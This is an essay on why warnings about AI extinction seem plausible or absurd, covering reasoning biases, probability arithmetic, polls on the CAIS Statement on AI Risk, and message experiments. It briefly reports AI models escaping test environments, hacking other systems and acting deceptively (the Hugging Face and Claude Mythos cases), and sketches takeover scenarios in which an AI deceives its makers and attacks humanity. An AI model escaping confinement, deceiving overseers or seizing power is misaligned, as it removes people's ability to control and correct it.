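We are confident that the grandmaster will win, though, because stronger players have beaten weaker ones in countless recorded games. We have no such record of superhuman AI systems competing with humanity. Chess players also start with equal pieces, whereas humanity would start with nearly all the power stations, factories and armies, and the AI would depend on people for its electricity. A grandmaster who gives up enough pieces at the start will lose to a much weaker player. In *AI 2027*, humans hand over their advantages one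 by one because the AI is so useful, and they have few left by the time it attacks.

Skill also matters more in some games than in others. Even a brilliant player can't beat a careful child at noughts and crosses, because either side can always force a draw. Whether the world is more like chess depends partly on facts about nature that an AI could discover but not change, such as whether anyone can build self-copying machines or hide an epidemic from good sensors.

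A common objection to the chess analogy is that the real world, unlike chess, has no fixed set of moves and contains much that nobody can see. A chess program can work out the consequences of a move exactly, or practise millions of times against itself. An AI planning to defeat humanity would have to learn by experiment, slowly and perhaps in view of the people it was trying to fool. This objection, which titotal also makes using Go, is a good reason to doubt anyone who is certain that the AI would succeed at its first attempt.

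But hidden information doesn't always protect the weaker side. Computer programs have beaten leading professionals at poker, in which players can't see each other's cards, although these programs too had practised on an enormous number of hands. The lack of fixed rules could also help the stronger player, since people can't guard against a move they don't know exists. Hidden information and the lack of fixed rules therefore make the result harder to predict, but not clearly better for humans.

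Even if AI could be soundly predicted to defeat humanity, it would not follow that everyone would die. A chess player can be checkmated with most of their pieces still on the board. The chess comparison supports the Existential Risk Observatory's fear of losing control better than Yudkowsky's picture of everyone dying in the same second, because what happens to the losers depends on what the winner wants. The comparison also assumes that there will be a contest, but a player's strength doesn't show whether they will ever want to play.

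## What makes a warning seem plausible or absurd?

Few readers can check a calculation about soot from burning cities or the chemistry of self-copying machines, so they judge many warnings about AI partly by how believable they sound. Psychologists have studied such judgements since the 1970s, mostly with questions about diseases, floods, diplomacy and invented people. Only a few studies have covered AI, so applying the rest to it means assuming that people judge AI in much the same way as they judge those other topics.

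### Why a longer story can seem likelier

A story can't be more probable than any one of its parts. A deadly flood caused by a California earthquake is one kind of deadly flood, so it can't be more likely than a deadly flood in general. People often judge the more detailed story to be more likely, an error that Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, called the conjunction fallacy.

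In July 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely break off diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that this would happen and the Soviet Union would also invade Poland that year. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14 per cent for the break alone and 0.47 per cent for the break and the invasion together, although two events together cannot be more likely than either one alone. Students made the same error about floods. One group put the chance of a North American flood drowning more than 1,000 people at 2.2 per cent, while another put the chance of such a flood caused by a Californian earthquake at 3.1 per cent.

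Tversky and Kahneman think that adding a Soviet invasion of Poland made a diplomatic break seem more likely by giving it a cause. Poland was under martial law at the time, so an invasion was easy to imagine, and a diplomatic break would have followed naturally. In another experiment, students read about a convicted smuggler under police investigation. They thought it more likely that he had killed an employee when the statement added that he did it to stop the employee from talking to the police. Adding a motive raises people's estimates if the motive is believable but wouldn't have occurred to them.

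*AI 2027* describes an AI that kills people because they are in the way of its factories. Readers who had never thought of that motive may find the killing more believable after reading about it.

Each forecaster in Istanbul saw only one version of the question, so the experiment can't show which group was wrong. Mentioning the invasion may have made the second group's estimates too high, or the first group's may have been too low because its members didn't think of Poland. Neither event happened in 1983, but that is weak evidence when both estimates were below 1 per cent. A sceptic could therefore cite the experiment to argue that detailed AI scenarios inflate people's fears, and someone who shares those fears could reply that the scenarios alert people to dangers they would otherwise overlook.

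The error is also far from universal. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged that they had designed their problems to produce it. They asked students what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second group is part of the first, but 65 per cent of the students gave it a higher figure. When they asked instead how many men out of 100 belonged to each group, only 25 per cent made the error.

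In the most famous experiment on the conjunction fallacy, people read about Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student, and tend to think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Leung, Wong and colleagues repeated it with 1,032 people and found the effect again for Linda but not for a second character, James. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) attributes the fallacy to random variation in people's judgements, while *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy* notes that researchers still have no generally accepted explanation. Marshall and Meins (2026), in *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making*, found that thinking aloud reduced adults' errors about people's characters but not about drawing poker chips. Stopping to think may therefore help readers judge a story without improving their arithmetic.

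### What people remember and what they dread

People also tend to judge an event more likely if examples of it come easily to mind, a tendency psychologists call the availability heuristic. Tversky and Kahneman asked students how many seven-letter words ending in "-ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel, and the median answer was 13.4. Other students were asked about seven-letter words with "n" as the second-last letter, and their median answer was only 4.7, even though these include all the seven-letter words ending in "-ing".

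In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, written long before *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2008) applied research on cognitive biases to how people judge global catastrophes. In one experiment the chapter describes, people thought accidents and disease killed equal numbers, although disease killed about sixteen times as many. A follow-up study found that such errors closely matched how often two newspapers reported each cause of death.

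Availability, the tendency to judge a risk by how easily examples come to mind, could make an AI catastrophe seem too likely or too unlikely, depending on whether people think of films or history. People on flood plains often treat the worst flood they have experienced as the worst possible, and Yudkowsky suspects that people underestimate the risk of human extinction for a similar reason, since nobody has lived through an extinction. But people have seen films about it, and he complains that journalists cite the *Terminator* films as if they were documentaries. He had no experiments on extinction to draw on. The British polls in which more people picked AI from a list than named it unprompted suggest that it doesn't come readily to mind, but they don't show whether people over- or underestimate the risk.

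Other psychologists, including Paul Slovic and Baruch Fischhoff, studied why some hazards frighten people more than their death tolls would suggest. In *Rating the Risks*, they asked several groups to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest. Experts ranked it much lower, and their rankings closely followed the number of deaths each one caused per year.

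However, the groups largely agreed about the nature of nuclear power's risks. They saw them as involuntary, uncontrollable, unfamiliar, catastrophic and dreadful, and rated nuclear power at or near the extreme on every undesirable characteristic. Almost 40 per cent of the people who estimated its death toll expected more than 10,000 deaths if the next year were disastrous. An official study had estimated 3,300 deaths for the worst credible accident, but it counted only prompt deaths, so the public's error was probably smaller than these figures suggest. Yudkowsky also criticises the study's method of questioning experts, which tends to produce overconfident estimates.

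In *Perception of risk* (1987), Slovic argued that well-meant policies may fail if officials don't understand how people think about hazards. For *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024) asked people to rate 1,004 risks, including AI and nuclear energy. As in older research, dread and fatality were closely associated with how risky people thought something was, but unfamiliarity was no longer a clearly separate influence.

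Participants in that study rated the words "artificial intelligence", so they may have been thinking of jobs or privacy rather than epidemics. Dread is also different from belief, since someone can dread a nuclear war and think it very unlikely. This research helps explain why AI alarms some people, but is less useful for explaining why others find the warnings absurd.

For many technologies, people who see large benefits tend to see small risks. Yudkowsky describes experiments in which people judged a technology safer after learning about its benefits, even though that information had no bearing on safety. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) describes this pattern as consistent across several fields, and studies perceptions of AI among 119 experts and 1,100 members of the public. YouGov's 2023 poll found that the heaviest users of AI worried most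 about extinction. This does not fit the pattern if heavy use reflects enthusiasm, but people who use AI often may do so because their job requires it.

### Multiplying steps and adding up routes

Critics of AI scenarios often multiply the chances of the individual steps, as Marcus did with *AI 2027*. If a catastrophe needs five steps and each has a 50 per cent chance, the chance of all five is about 3 per cent. This supports the sceptics, because the whole story is unlikely even though no single step seems far-fetched.

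People who warn about AI can reply that a catastrophe could happen in many ways. Suppose there are ten independent routes to one, each with a 3 per cent chance. The chance that none happens is 0.97 to the power of ten, or about 74 per cent, which leaves a 26 per cent chance of at least one. A critic could therefore be right that each route is improbable and still be wrong to dismiss the overall danger.

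Yudkowsky cites work by Tversky and Kahneman, who found that people overestimate the chance that several likely events will all happen and underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely events will. For example, seven independent events with a 90 per cent chance each will all happen only 48 per cent of the time. If people think about AI in the same way, they will believe any one detailed scenario too readily and worry too little about the chance that at least one of the many possible scenarios will happen.

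Both calculations assume that the steps or routes are independent, which is rarely true. In a chain, the probability used for each step should be its chance of happening if the earlier steps have already happened. An AI that could deceive its makers for years would probably be good at other things, such as designing a pathogen. If the first step has a 50 per cent chance and each later one then has a 90 per cent chance, the chance of all five is about 33 per cent. But an early step could also alert people to the danger. If that cut the chance of each later step to 20 per cent, the chance of all five would be less than 0.1 per cent.

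Routes depend on each other when they have a common requirement. Suppose all ten routes need a superhuman AI that is hostile to people, and the chance of such an AI is 10 per cent. If it exists, each route has a 30 per cent chance of working. Each route's overall chance is still 3 per cent, but the chance of a catastrophe by any of them is just under 10 per cent, instead of the 26 per cent it would be if the routes were independent. Adding more routes could never raise it above 10 per cent, because they would all need the same AI. People who accept these assumptions would learn more by arguing about whether anyone will build a hostile superhuman AI than about which weapon it would use.

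A superhuman AI would make every step easier, which raises the sceptics' estimate, but it would also make every route depend on the same machine, which lowers the other side's estimate.

Either side can also get the answer it wants by dividing up the problem differently. A sceptic who splits a step with a 50 per cent chance into two steps, and gives each a 50 per cent chance, halves the estimated probability of catastrophe. Each step should have about a 71 per cent chance, so that the two multiplied together still give 50 per cent. Someone who counts two versions of the same route to catastrophe as separate routes overstates the probability.

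*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) uses a series of premises to estimate the danger, and puts the chance that power-seeking AI will cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or something comparably bad) by 2070 at more than 10 per cent. It treats estimates from the premises as lower bounds, because a catastrophe could happen even if some of the premises were false. But it concedes that the general picture feels like "a very specific way things could go".

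People's estimates in these sums may all be wrong in the same direction. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) looked at forecasts of several kinds of catastrophe. For one with no obvious connection to AI, the third of respondents most concerned about AI gave a 0.14 per cent chance by 2100, and the least concerned third gave 0.01 per cent. Someone who overestimates one route to disaster tenfold may therefore overestimate the others as well. If the ten routes really had a 0.3 per cent chance each, rather than 3, the total would be 3 per cent instead of 26. Underestimates could add up in the same way.

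### Why a gripping story can be easy to dismiss

Tversky and Kahneman's results seem to imply that a detailed AI scenario should convince more people than a vague warning. Yet critics have mocked *AI 2027* and Yudkowsky's microscopic machines largely for their details.

An added detail may make a warning more believable only if it fits the story. Tversky and Kahneman described an unimaginative man called Bill, who had been good at mathematics in school, and asked people how probable it was that he "is bored by music and plays jazz for a hobby". People thought this less probable than either half of the statement. *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy* reports that people often judge the probability of a combination of events by something like a weighted average of its parts. A new detail would then make a story more believable if it was more believable than the rest, and less believable if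 it was less believable than the rest. In probability theory, adding a detail can never make a story more probable.

If people judge a story by averaging the plausibility of its parts, that would explain why a single AI scenario can be both gripping and ridiculous. An engineered pathogen may seem a sensible addition to a story about hostile AI, while the corgi-like creatures in *AI 2027* may make the same reader stop taking it seriously. But averaging can't fully explain how people judge stories. An average can't be higher than both of its parts, yet in an experiment about a runner's race times, 48 per cent of students ranked a combination of two results above either result alone.

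Critics also change how people read a scenario. Students made fewer errors on a question about heart attacks when its wording led them to count people, and a critic who lists a scenario's steps may have a similar effect. A reader who at first found the scenario convincing could find it much less so after reading a review.

People can also enjoy a story without believing it. Yudkowsky thinks talk of human extinction puts people in the mindset of reading a novel, so they calmly discuss everyone's death even though a threat to Paris would horrify them. He admits this is only a personal observation, and the experiments on Bill and the runner had nothing to do with AI. Together they support a reasonable guess about how people react to AI scenarios.

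*Dark Speculation* (2025) suggests keeping what is useful in scenarios by having one group write them and another, working like insurance underwriters, estimate how often such events happen. One version of the mathematical argument for this assumes that the estimators make smaller errors about larger catastrophes, which seems doubtful for AI. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters and experts disagreed much more about extinction by an engineered pathogen than about a lesser catastrophe.

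### When to trust a sense of absurdity

A reader's sense that a warning is absurd is good evidence against it when it comes from knowledge the reader could put into words. For example, someone who laughs at the idea of a chatbot building a nuclear bomb may have noticed that the warning doesn't explain how anyone would obtain the uranium. That is a good reason for doubt unless the person giving the warning can explain that step.

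Failed predictions are also a reason for doubt. Yudkowsky admits he once gave a 90 per cent chance that AI would be developed between 2005 and 2025, and calls the statement "complete gibberish". Readers may fairly discount his later confidence a little, although it helps that he withdrew the prediction long before it could fail. But forecasters have also underestimated AI, which matched virologists on a written test years earlier than they expected.

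Known physical limits can justify even stronger doubts. RAND's conclusion that the world's nuclear warheads couldn't hit everyone depends mostly on the number of warheads and where people live. Such arguments can still fail if they leave something out. Lord Kelvin, a leading nineteenth-century physicist, argued from several independent calculations that the Earth was less than forty million years old, but it is more than a hundred times that age. In 1954 the American nuclear test Castle Bravo yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8 because its designers had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium.

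Unfamiliarity alone is a poor reason to reject a claim. When the physicist Leo Szilard proposed that a nuclear chain reaction could power a weapon, Enrico Fermi answered "Nuts!" because he thought the possibility too remote to investigate. Fermi went on to lead the team that built the first nuclear reactor, in 1942. The story shows that experts can be badly wrong to dismiss an idea. It doesn't show how often this happens, because people remember ideas like Szilard's that proved right and have forgotten most of those that deserved Fermi's answer.

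Resembling a film doesn't make a warning more or less likely to be true. Screenwriters choose plots because they are dramatic, and a novel about an asteroid impact doesn't change the chance of a real one. The resemblance matters only if the film is someone's main reason for believing the warning. Readers can test this by removing every mention of killer robots and checking whether an argument remains.

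*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates scenarios more systematically, by how good the evidence is and which way it points, rather than by how strange they sound. A scenario is "highly implausible" if the evidence against it is good and "weakly implausible" if that evidence is poor. By this standard, the idea that a chatbot could give a terrorist everything needed for a nuclear bomb is probably highly implausible. The evidence on whether AI will kill everyone is weak in both directions. These labels are not probabilities, and a government might reasonably act against a catastrophe that was only weakly plausible.

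Attributing other people's views to bias doesn't help anyone find out how dangerous AI is. Sceptics can say that vivid stories have fooled the worriers, worriers can say that sceptics can't imagine what they have never seen, and both may be right. Yudkowsky warns that every unwelcome truth will look like some psychological error, and advises people to show that their opponents have the facts wrong before discussing their psychology.

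### Do sceptical AI experts know the arguments?

Some AI experts may be unworried because they are unfamiliar with the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with training or work experience in AI, about two-thirds of them academics. Only 21 per cent knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63 per cent had never heard of it or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as keeping themselves running.

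People who knew the term better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, but the correlation was weak (r = −0.23), with familiarity accounting for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. The difference was larger for "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Of the people who knew that term, 15 per cent agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 per cent of the others.

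Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. The survey can't show this because it found only a correlation. Learning the arguments may make people worry, worried people may be more likely to look them up, or working in AI safety may lead to both. About 9 per cent of the respondents were safety researchers, who knew these terms better than the rest and were much more worried. Most of them came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. Because the correlation is weak, even this small group could account for a good part of it.

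The most concerned respondents also knew slightly less about the technical side of machine learning. A sceptic would be just as unjustified in concluding from this that people worry because they don't understand how AI works. Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed took part, and they may have had stronger views than those who didn't.

Few survey respondents seem to have found the whole subject absurd. 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent thought that people generally overstate those risks, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both. Field thinks "cartoonish" public versions of the danger, such as *Terminator*, may put experts off. One respondent gave as an example of a misconception the idea that AI will become conscious and try to eliminate humans "like many movies".

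Field also tested whether reading about the danger changes experts' minds. Each person read one of four passages, including an explanation by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a vivid account of the near future and an ordinary news article for comparison. None had a clear effect on people's views. But only 87 people, about 22 per passage, reached the follow-up questions, so the survey could easily have missed a modest change.

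## Do warnings and comparisons with nuclear war change what people believe?

The best-known warning about AI is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, published on 30 May 2023. It reads: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." CAIS wanted to make it easier for people to voice their most serious fears about AI, and to show how many experts shared them.

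### What the signers agreed to

The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the world's most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The leaders of Meta did not sign. Some signers had worked on nuclear weapons or climate change and evidently didn't think the statement belittled those causes. They included Angela Kane, a former United Nations High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, Alan Robock, a climate scientist known for research on nuclear winter, and Bill McKibben, a climate campaigner.

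The statement contains no probability, date or explanation of how AI would cause extinction, so agreeing with it commits a person to very little. Someone could sign it whether they put the chance at 1 per cent or 90 per cent. It mentions pandemics and nuclear war only as other problems that deserve attention, so a signer need not believe that AI would cause either.

Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* points out that readers can take "alongside" to mean that AI is just as important as nuclear war, that it belongs in roughly the same class, or only that governments should include it among the risks they work on. The last reading is easy to accept, but the first needs evidence about the size of the danger. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War",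 encouraged a strong reading.

### How many people agree

On 2–3 June 2023, Rethink Priorities put the statement to 2,407 US adults. It estimated that 59 per cent of the population agreed and 26 per cent disagreed. In July, YouGov found that 70 per cent of 1,001 US voters agreed, according to the AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI*. The institute, which commissioned the poll, campaigns for oversight of AI. The two polls sampled different groups, so they don't show that support grew between June and July.

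The polling company Deltapoll put nearly the same words to about 1,100 adults in each of nine countries for *International survey of public opinion on AI safety*, from the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. Public First's *AI Safety* reports another British poll. *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of students at one university.

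| Group | Source | Agree |
|---|---|---|
| US voters, July 2023 | AI Policy Institute | 70% |
| US adults, June 2023 | Rethink Priorities | 59% |
| South Korean adults, October 2023 | Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation | 56% |
| British public | Public First | 48% |
| German adults, October 2023 | Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation | 40% |
| Harvard undergraduates, April 2024 | Hirabayashi and colleagues | about 40% |

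Of the nine countries, South Korea had the highest agreement and Germany the lowest. But no more than 13 per cent of Germans disagreed, so nearly half took neither side. In the June study, only 12 per cent of Americans were neutral. Among people who took a side, Germans favoured the statement by at least three to one and Americans by a little over two to one. In nearly all nine countries, more than half were also worried about people using AI to help design biological weapons, a danger that isn't in the statement.

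The Harvard figure comes from 273 students who passed a reading check. Those who had taken a computer science class on AI were more likely to agree. The class may have persuaded them, or students who already took AI seriously may have been more likely to enrol. When Hirabayashi and colleagues asked students to describe their biggest concerns about generative AI, 44 answers were about lost jobs, 13 about misuse and 9 about extinction.

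People can also agree with the statement without worrying much. In both April and June, Rethink Priorities estimated that about seven in ten Americans worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, reviewed American polls and found that most people agreed with the statement, but fewer than 1 per cent called AI the most important political issue.

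### Why some people disagreed

Rethink Priorities asked another 1,101 Americans whether they agreed with the statement and why. It then sorted the reasons given by the 342 who disagreed. The most common reason, given by 36 per cent, was that other problems mattered more, and many of these people named climate change. "It's not nuclear war bad," one wrote. Younger people who disagreed gave this reason more often than older ones (43 per cent compared with 28 per cent).

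Another 23 per cent said that AI would not cause extinction. Some of them feared other harms, such as governments using AI against their own people. About 22 per cent said that AI was not dangerous yet. One of them remembered writing a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, "and here we are 39 years later". Nine per cent thought that people would always control AI, and the same share pointed to its benefits.

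Only about ten of the 342 people mentioned science fiction, which is surprising if the resemblance to films is a main reason for disbelief. But people may not know why they find something hard to believe, or may prefer to give a more serious reason. Rethink Priorities warns that some of the explanations could be rationalisations.

The claim that AI isn't dangerous yet is a good argument against treating it as an emergency, but a weaker one against preparing for the danger, unless that danger will arrive slowly enough for governments to respond. Several people who made this claim seemed to think no further argument was needed.

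Many of the objections were to the ranking. A person who thinks AI less urgent than nuclear war may still want strict rules for it, so the 26 per cent who disagreed in the first study did not all oppose AI safety measures. The comparison may have lost the statement some support by reminding people of problems they cared about more. It may also have helped by making clear that the signers meant something worse than lost jobs. Rethink Priorities suggested testing messages with and without such comparisons, but nobody seems to have published such a test of the statement itself.

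### How far the comparison with nuclear weapons holds

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, argued in the center's press release that the world had cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war and that future AI needs "the same level of effort". He said people should be having the conversations that nuclear scientists had "before the creation of the atomic bomb". His argument depends on the scale of the possible harm and the need for international rules, and it doesn't require AI to work like a bomb.

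Competition between states is another similarity between AI and nuclear weapons. A country that slows AI development alone may fall behind a rival that doesn't, which is also why nuclear powers have been reluctant to disarm alone. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes American focus groups in which some conservative men had a similar worry, that US rules would do nothing to restrain China. Most of these men supported a binding international agreement.

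The history of nuclear weapons is less encouraging than Hendrycks suggests. Some atomic scientists warned of an arms race before the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 but didn't prevent one. In 1957 governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and in 1968 they agreed on the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. If AI followed the same course, effective rules would come long after the first disaster.

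Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that people remember the destruction of cities in war but have no comparable memories of a disaster caused by AI. They discuss *The Day After*, a film about nuclear war that influenced American opinion in 1983. Its viewers knew the pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and many millions of people still remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War.

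Trippenbach and colleagues accept that AI could cause extinction, and object only to using the comparison with nuclear war to persuade people. AI has not caused a disaster like Hiroshima, which helps explain why the danger is hard to imagine. This is weaker evidence that the danger is small, since nuclear weapons had not caused such a disaster by 1944 either. But by then physicists had built a working reactor and could roughly calculate a bomb's effects, while nobody can make a similar calculation for AI.

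Unlike nuclear weapons, AI has many everyday uses, a difference beyond those that the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable noted. Banning AI would deprive the public of far more than restricting enriched uranium does. One person who disagreed with the statement told Rethink Priorities that AI needed control "like nuclear weapons" but could also improve daily life.

AI is also much easier to copy than a nuclear weapon. A bomb-maker needs more uranium for each new bomb, but anyone with an AI model's files can duplicate them at almost no cost. Inspectors can count nuclear material, but they have no equivalent way to count copies of a model. However, training the most capable models takes large numbers of specialised chips, which governments can try to track. The comparison with nuclear weapons is therefore more useful for controlling who can build such a model than for stopping a finished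 one from spreading.

### Headlines about catastrophe

Some critics fear that talk of extinction makes people care less about harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and fake videos. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three online experiments between February and June 2024, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Of the 10,800 participants, 1,500 were in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States. Depending on their group, participants saw five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits. A control group saw none. To keep the style similar across groups, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times.

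The headlines about catastrophe seem to have made people rate AI as slightly more capable of causing one. On a five-point scale, the increase was 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, equivalent to about one reader in four moving up a point. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which ratings increased by 0.31 points, but this was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the number of tests.

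People in every group thought AI more likely to cause the present harms than a catastrophe, and reading about catastrophe did not consistently reduce their concern about those harms. In the first experiment, people who read about catastrophe rated AI as slightly more capable of causing the present harms. In the second, readers of the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed significance after the correction (P = 0.051). The third and largest experiment found no such drop. The researchers had preregistered 69 hypotheses, so they could expect an occasional result like this by chance.

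Participants rated on a five-point scale how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each outcome, which mixes two beliefs. Readers could decide that AI might be able to destroy humanity without thinking it more likely to do so. Hoes and Gilardi noticed the problem and added separate questions about likelihood and impact, but the effect they report most clearly is on capability. The experiment also can't show the effect of years of such news, because participants saw only five headlines in one session.

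*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review about the habit of treating machines as if they were people, also considers this experiment. It accepts that the result counts against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but notes that the result does not show what happens to funding and regulation. A government has a limited number of officials, so it could neglect present harms even if voters remained just as concerned about them.

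### Famous names and a real incident

The Statement on AI Risk contains no argument, so its persuasiveness depends mostly on who signed it. Two studies suggest that expert authority isn't very persuasive to people who are new to the subject.

AI Impacts surveyed about 570 people in four polls for *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Respondents estimated the chance that very advanced AI would make humanity extinct or substantially disempower it, read one of eleven arguments, and then estimated it again. The argument from expert opinion was least effective at raising the estimates. Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of control were most effective, ahead of those about AI systems as dangerous new agents.

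This ranking is uncertain because the main poll had only about 45 people for each argument. People found none of the arguments very convincing, rating each between 2 and 3 out of 5 on average, including one that the researchers added only for comparison. In the first poll, participants were much more likely to lower their estimates than to raise them, so reading an argument for a danger can leave people less worried about it.

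Engagious used dial tests, in which people turn a dial to rate a message as they hear it. Its first script, in July 2026, cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

For the second round, in August, the firm replaced the three names with an account of an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard about this, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, they stopped seeing the future dangers as "implausible cases of fearmongering".

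The firm doesn't give the number of participants. It also changed other parts of the script, so it is impossible to tell how much effect the incident alone had. The new version included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and people then brought up *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek*. The result still fits Trippenbach and colleagues' view that people find a danger easier to believe in once something like it has happened.

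A real incident can also convince people of more than the evidence supports. The Hugging Face case and Claude Mythos Preview's escape from its restricted environment are both only slight evidence that an AI would kill everyone.

### Before and after an event at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares gave a short talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then discussed it with Soares for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers 89 audience members gave before and after the event.

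The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, rose from 50 to 70 per cent. This makes the change look larger than it was, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by one, from 40–60 to 60–80 per cent. The mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 raised their estimates and 6 lowered them.

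Newcomers were the most likely to change their estimates. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them, though ten people are too few to show a pattern. Newcomers have more to learn from an hour's discussion, but they are also less able to notice what the speaker leaves out.

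The audience was already far more worried than most people. Before the talk, 93 per cent agreed with the Statement on AI Risk, compared with about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates two years earlier. Only four of the 89 audience members were undergraduates, and all 89 had chosen to attend an event about a book with an alarming title. Their median estimate of 50 per cent was ten times that of AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. However, the Harvard question included the assumption that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", which probably raised the estimates.

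About 180 people attended, and 40 of them answered the first survey but not the second. If the unconvinced were more likely to leave early or skip the second survey, the reported average rise would overstate the real one. Others may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, even in an anonymous poll. The event seems to have changed some minds that evening, but without a later survey, we can't tell whether the change lasted.

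### What people are willing to do

People can believe that AI might cause extinction without being very concerned about it, or be concerned without doing anything. Trippenbach and colleagues, who want more public pressure for AI regulation, therefore looked for messages that would make people act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a politician. On 20–21 October 2025 they showed each of 1,063 Americans 15 sets of four messages and asked which message in each set was the most compelling and which the least. There were 18 messages, three each about jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and extinction.

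Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest people. Messages about extinction did worst overall. According to the paper's summary, extinction was the worst theme in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

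This method compares messages with each other. Someone who found all 18 compelling would still have to call some of them the least compelling, so the test can't show that warnings of extinction have no effect or put people off. It also didn't record whether anyone went on to sign a petition. With only three messages per theme, the wording of one could change the theme's average a good deal. For example, a message about an AI therapist that made a user doubt reality did so badly that it lowered the average for mental health.

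Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to relate to a danger outside their own experience. All three may contribute, but the message test can't distinguish them from the simpler explanation that many people think extinction by AI is unlikely.

People can support measures against a catastrophe without believing it will happen. In the first round of Engagious' focus groups, participants supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86 per cent of 1,007 likely US voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. That figure is a poor measure of fear, because people may want an off switch as a precaution.

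Belief does not reliably lead to action. In The Argument's poll, most voters who expected AI to cause extinction left it off their list of top issues. Rethink Priorities cautioned in 2023 that people who agree with the Statement on AI Risk may not support the specific policies needed to make it a priority. Conservatives in the Engagious groups, by contrast, distrusted "more regulation" as a concept but were more receptive to particular measures, such as requiring AI companies to report worrying incidents.

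## Why do journalists and scientists question the motives behind the warnings?

Many of the best-known warnings about AI come from companies that sell it. Critics suspect these companies of using the warnings to advertise how powerful their products are, to invite rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, or to draw attention away from harm that AI already does. Critics often make all three accusations together, but each needs its own evidence.

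### Warnings as advertising

A company that says its model could help someone start an epidemic is also saying that the model is very good at biology, which might appeal to drug companies and investors. Ortutay (2026) noted in the Associated Press story *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* that Anthropic was planning to offer shares to the public in autumn 2026. The epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina asked in Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026) whether the warnings made that September were a ploy to raise valuations before a share sale. Jetelina didn't know, and guessed that the truth was "somewhere in the middle".

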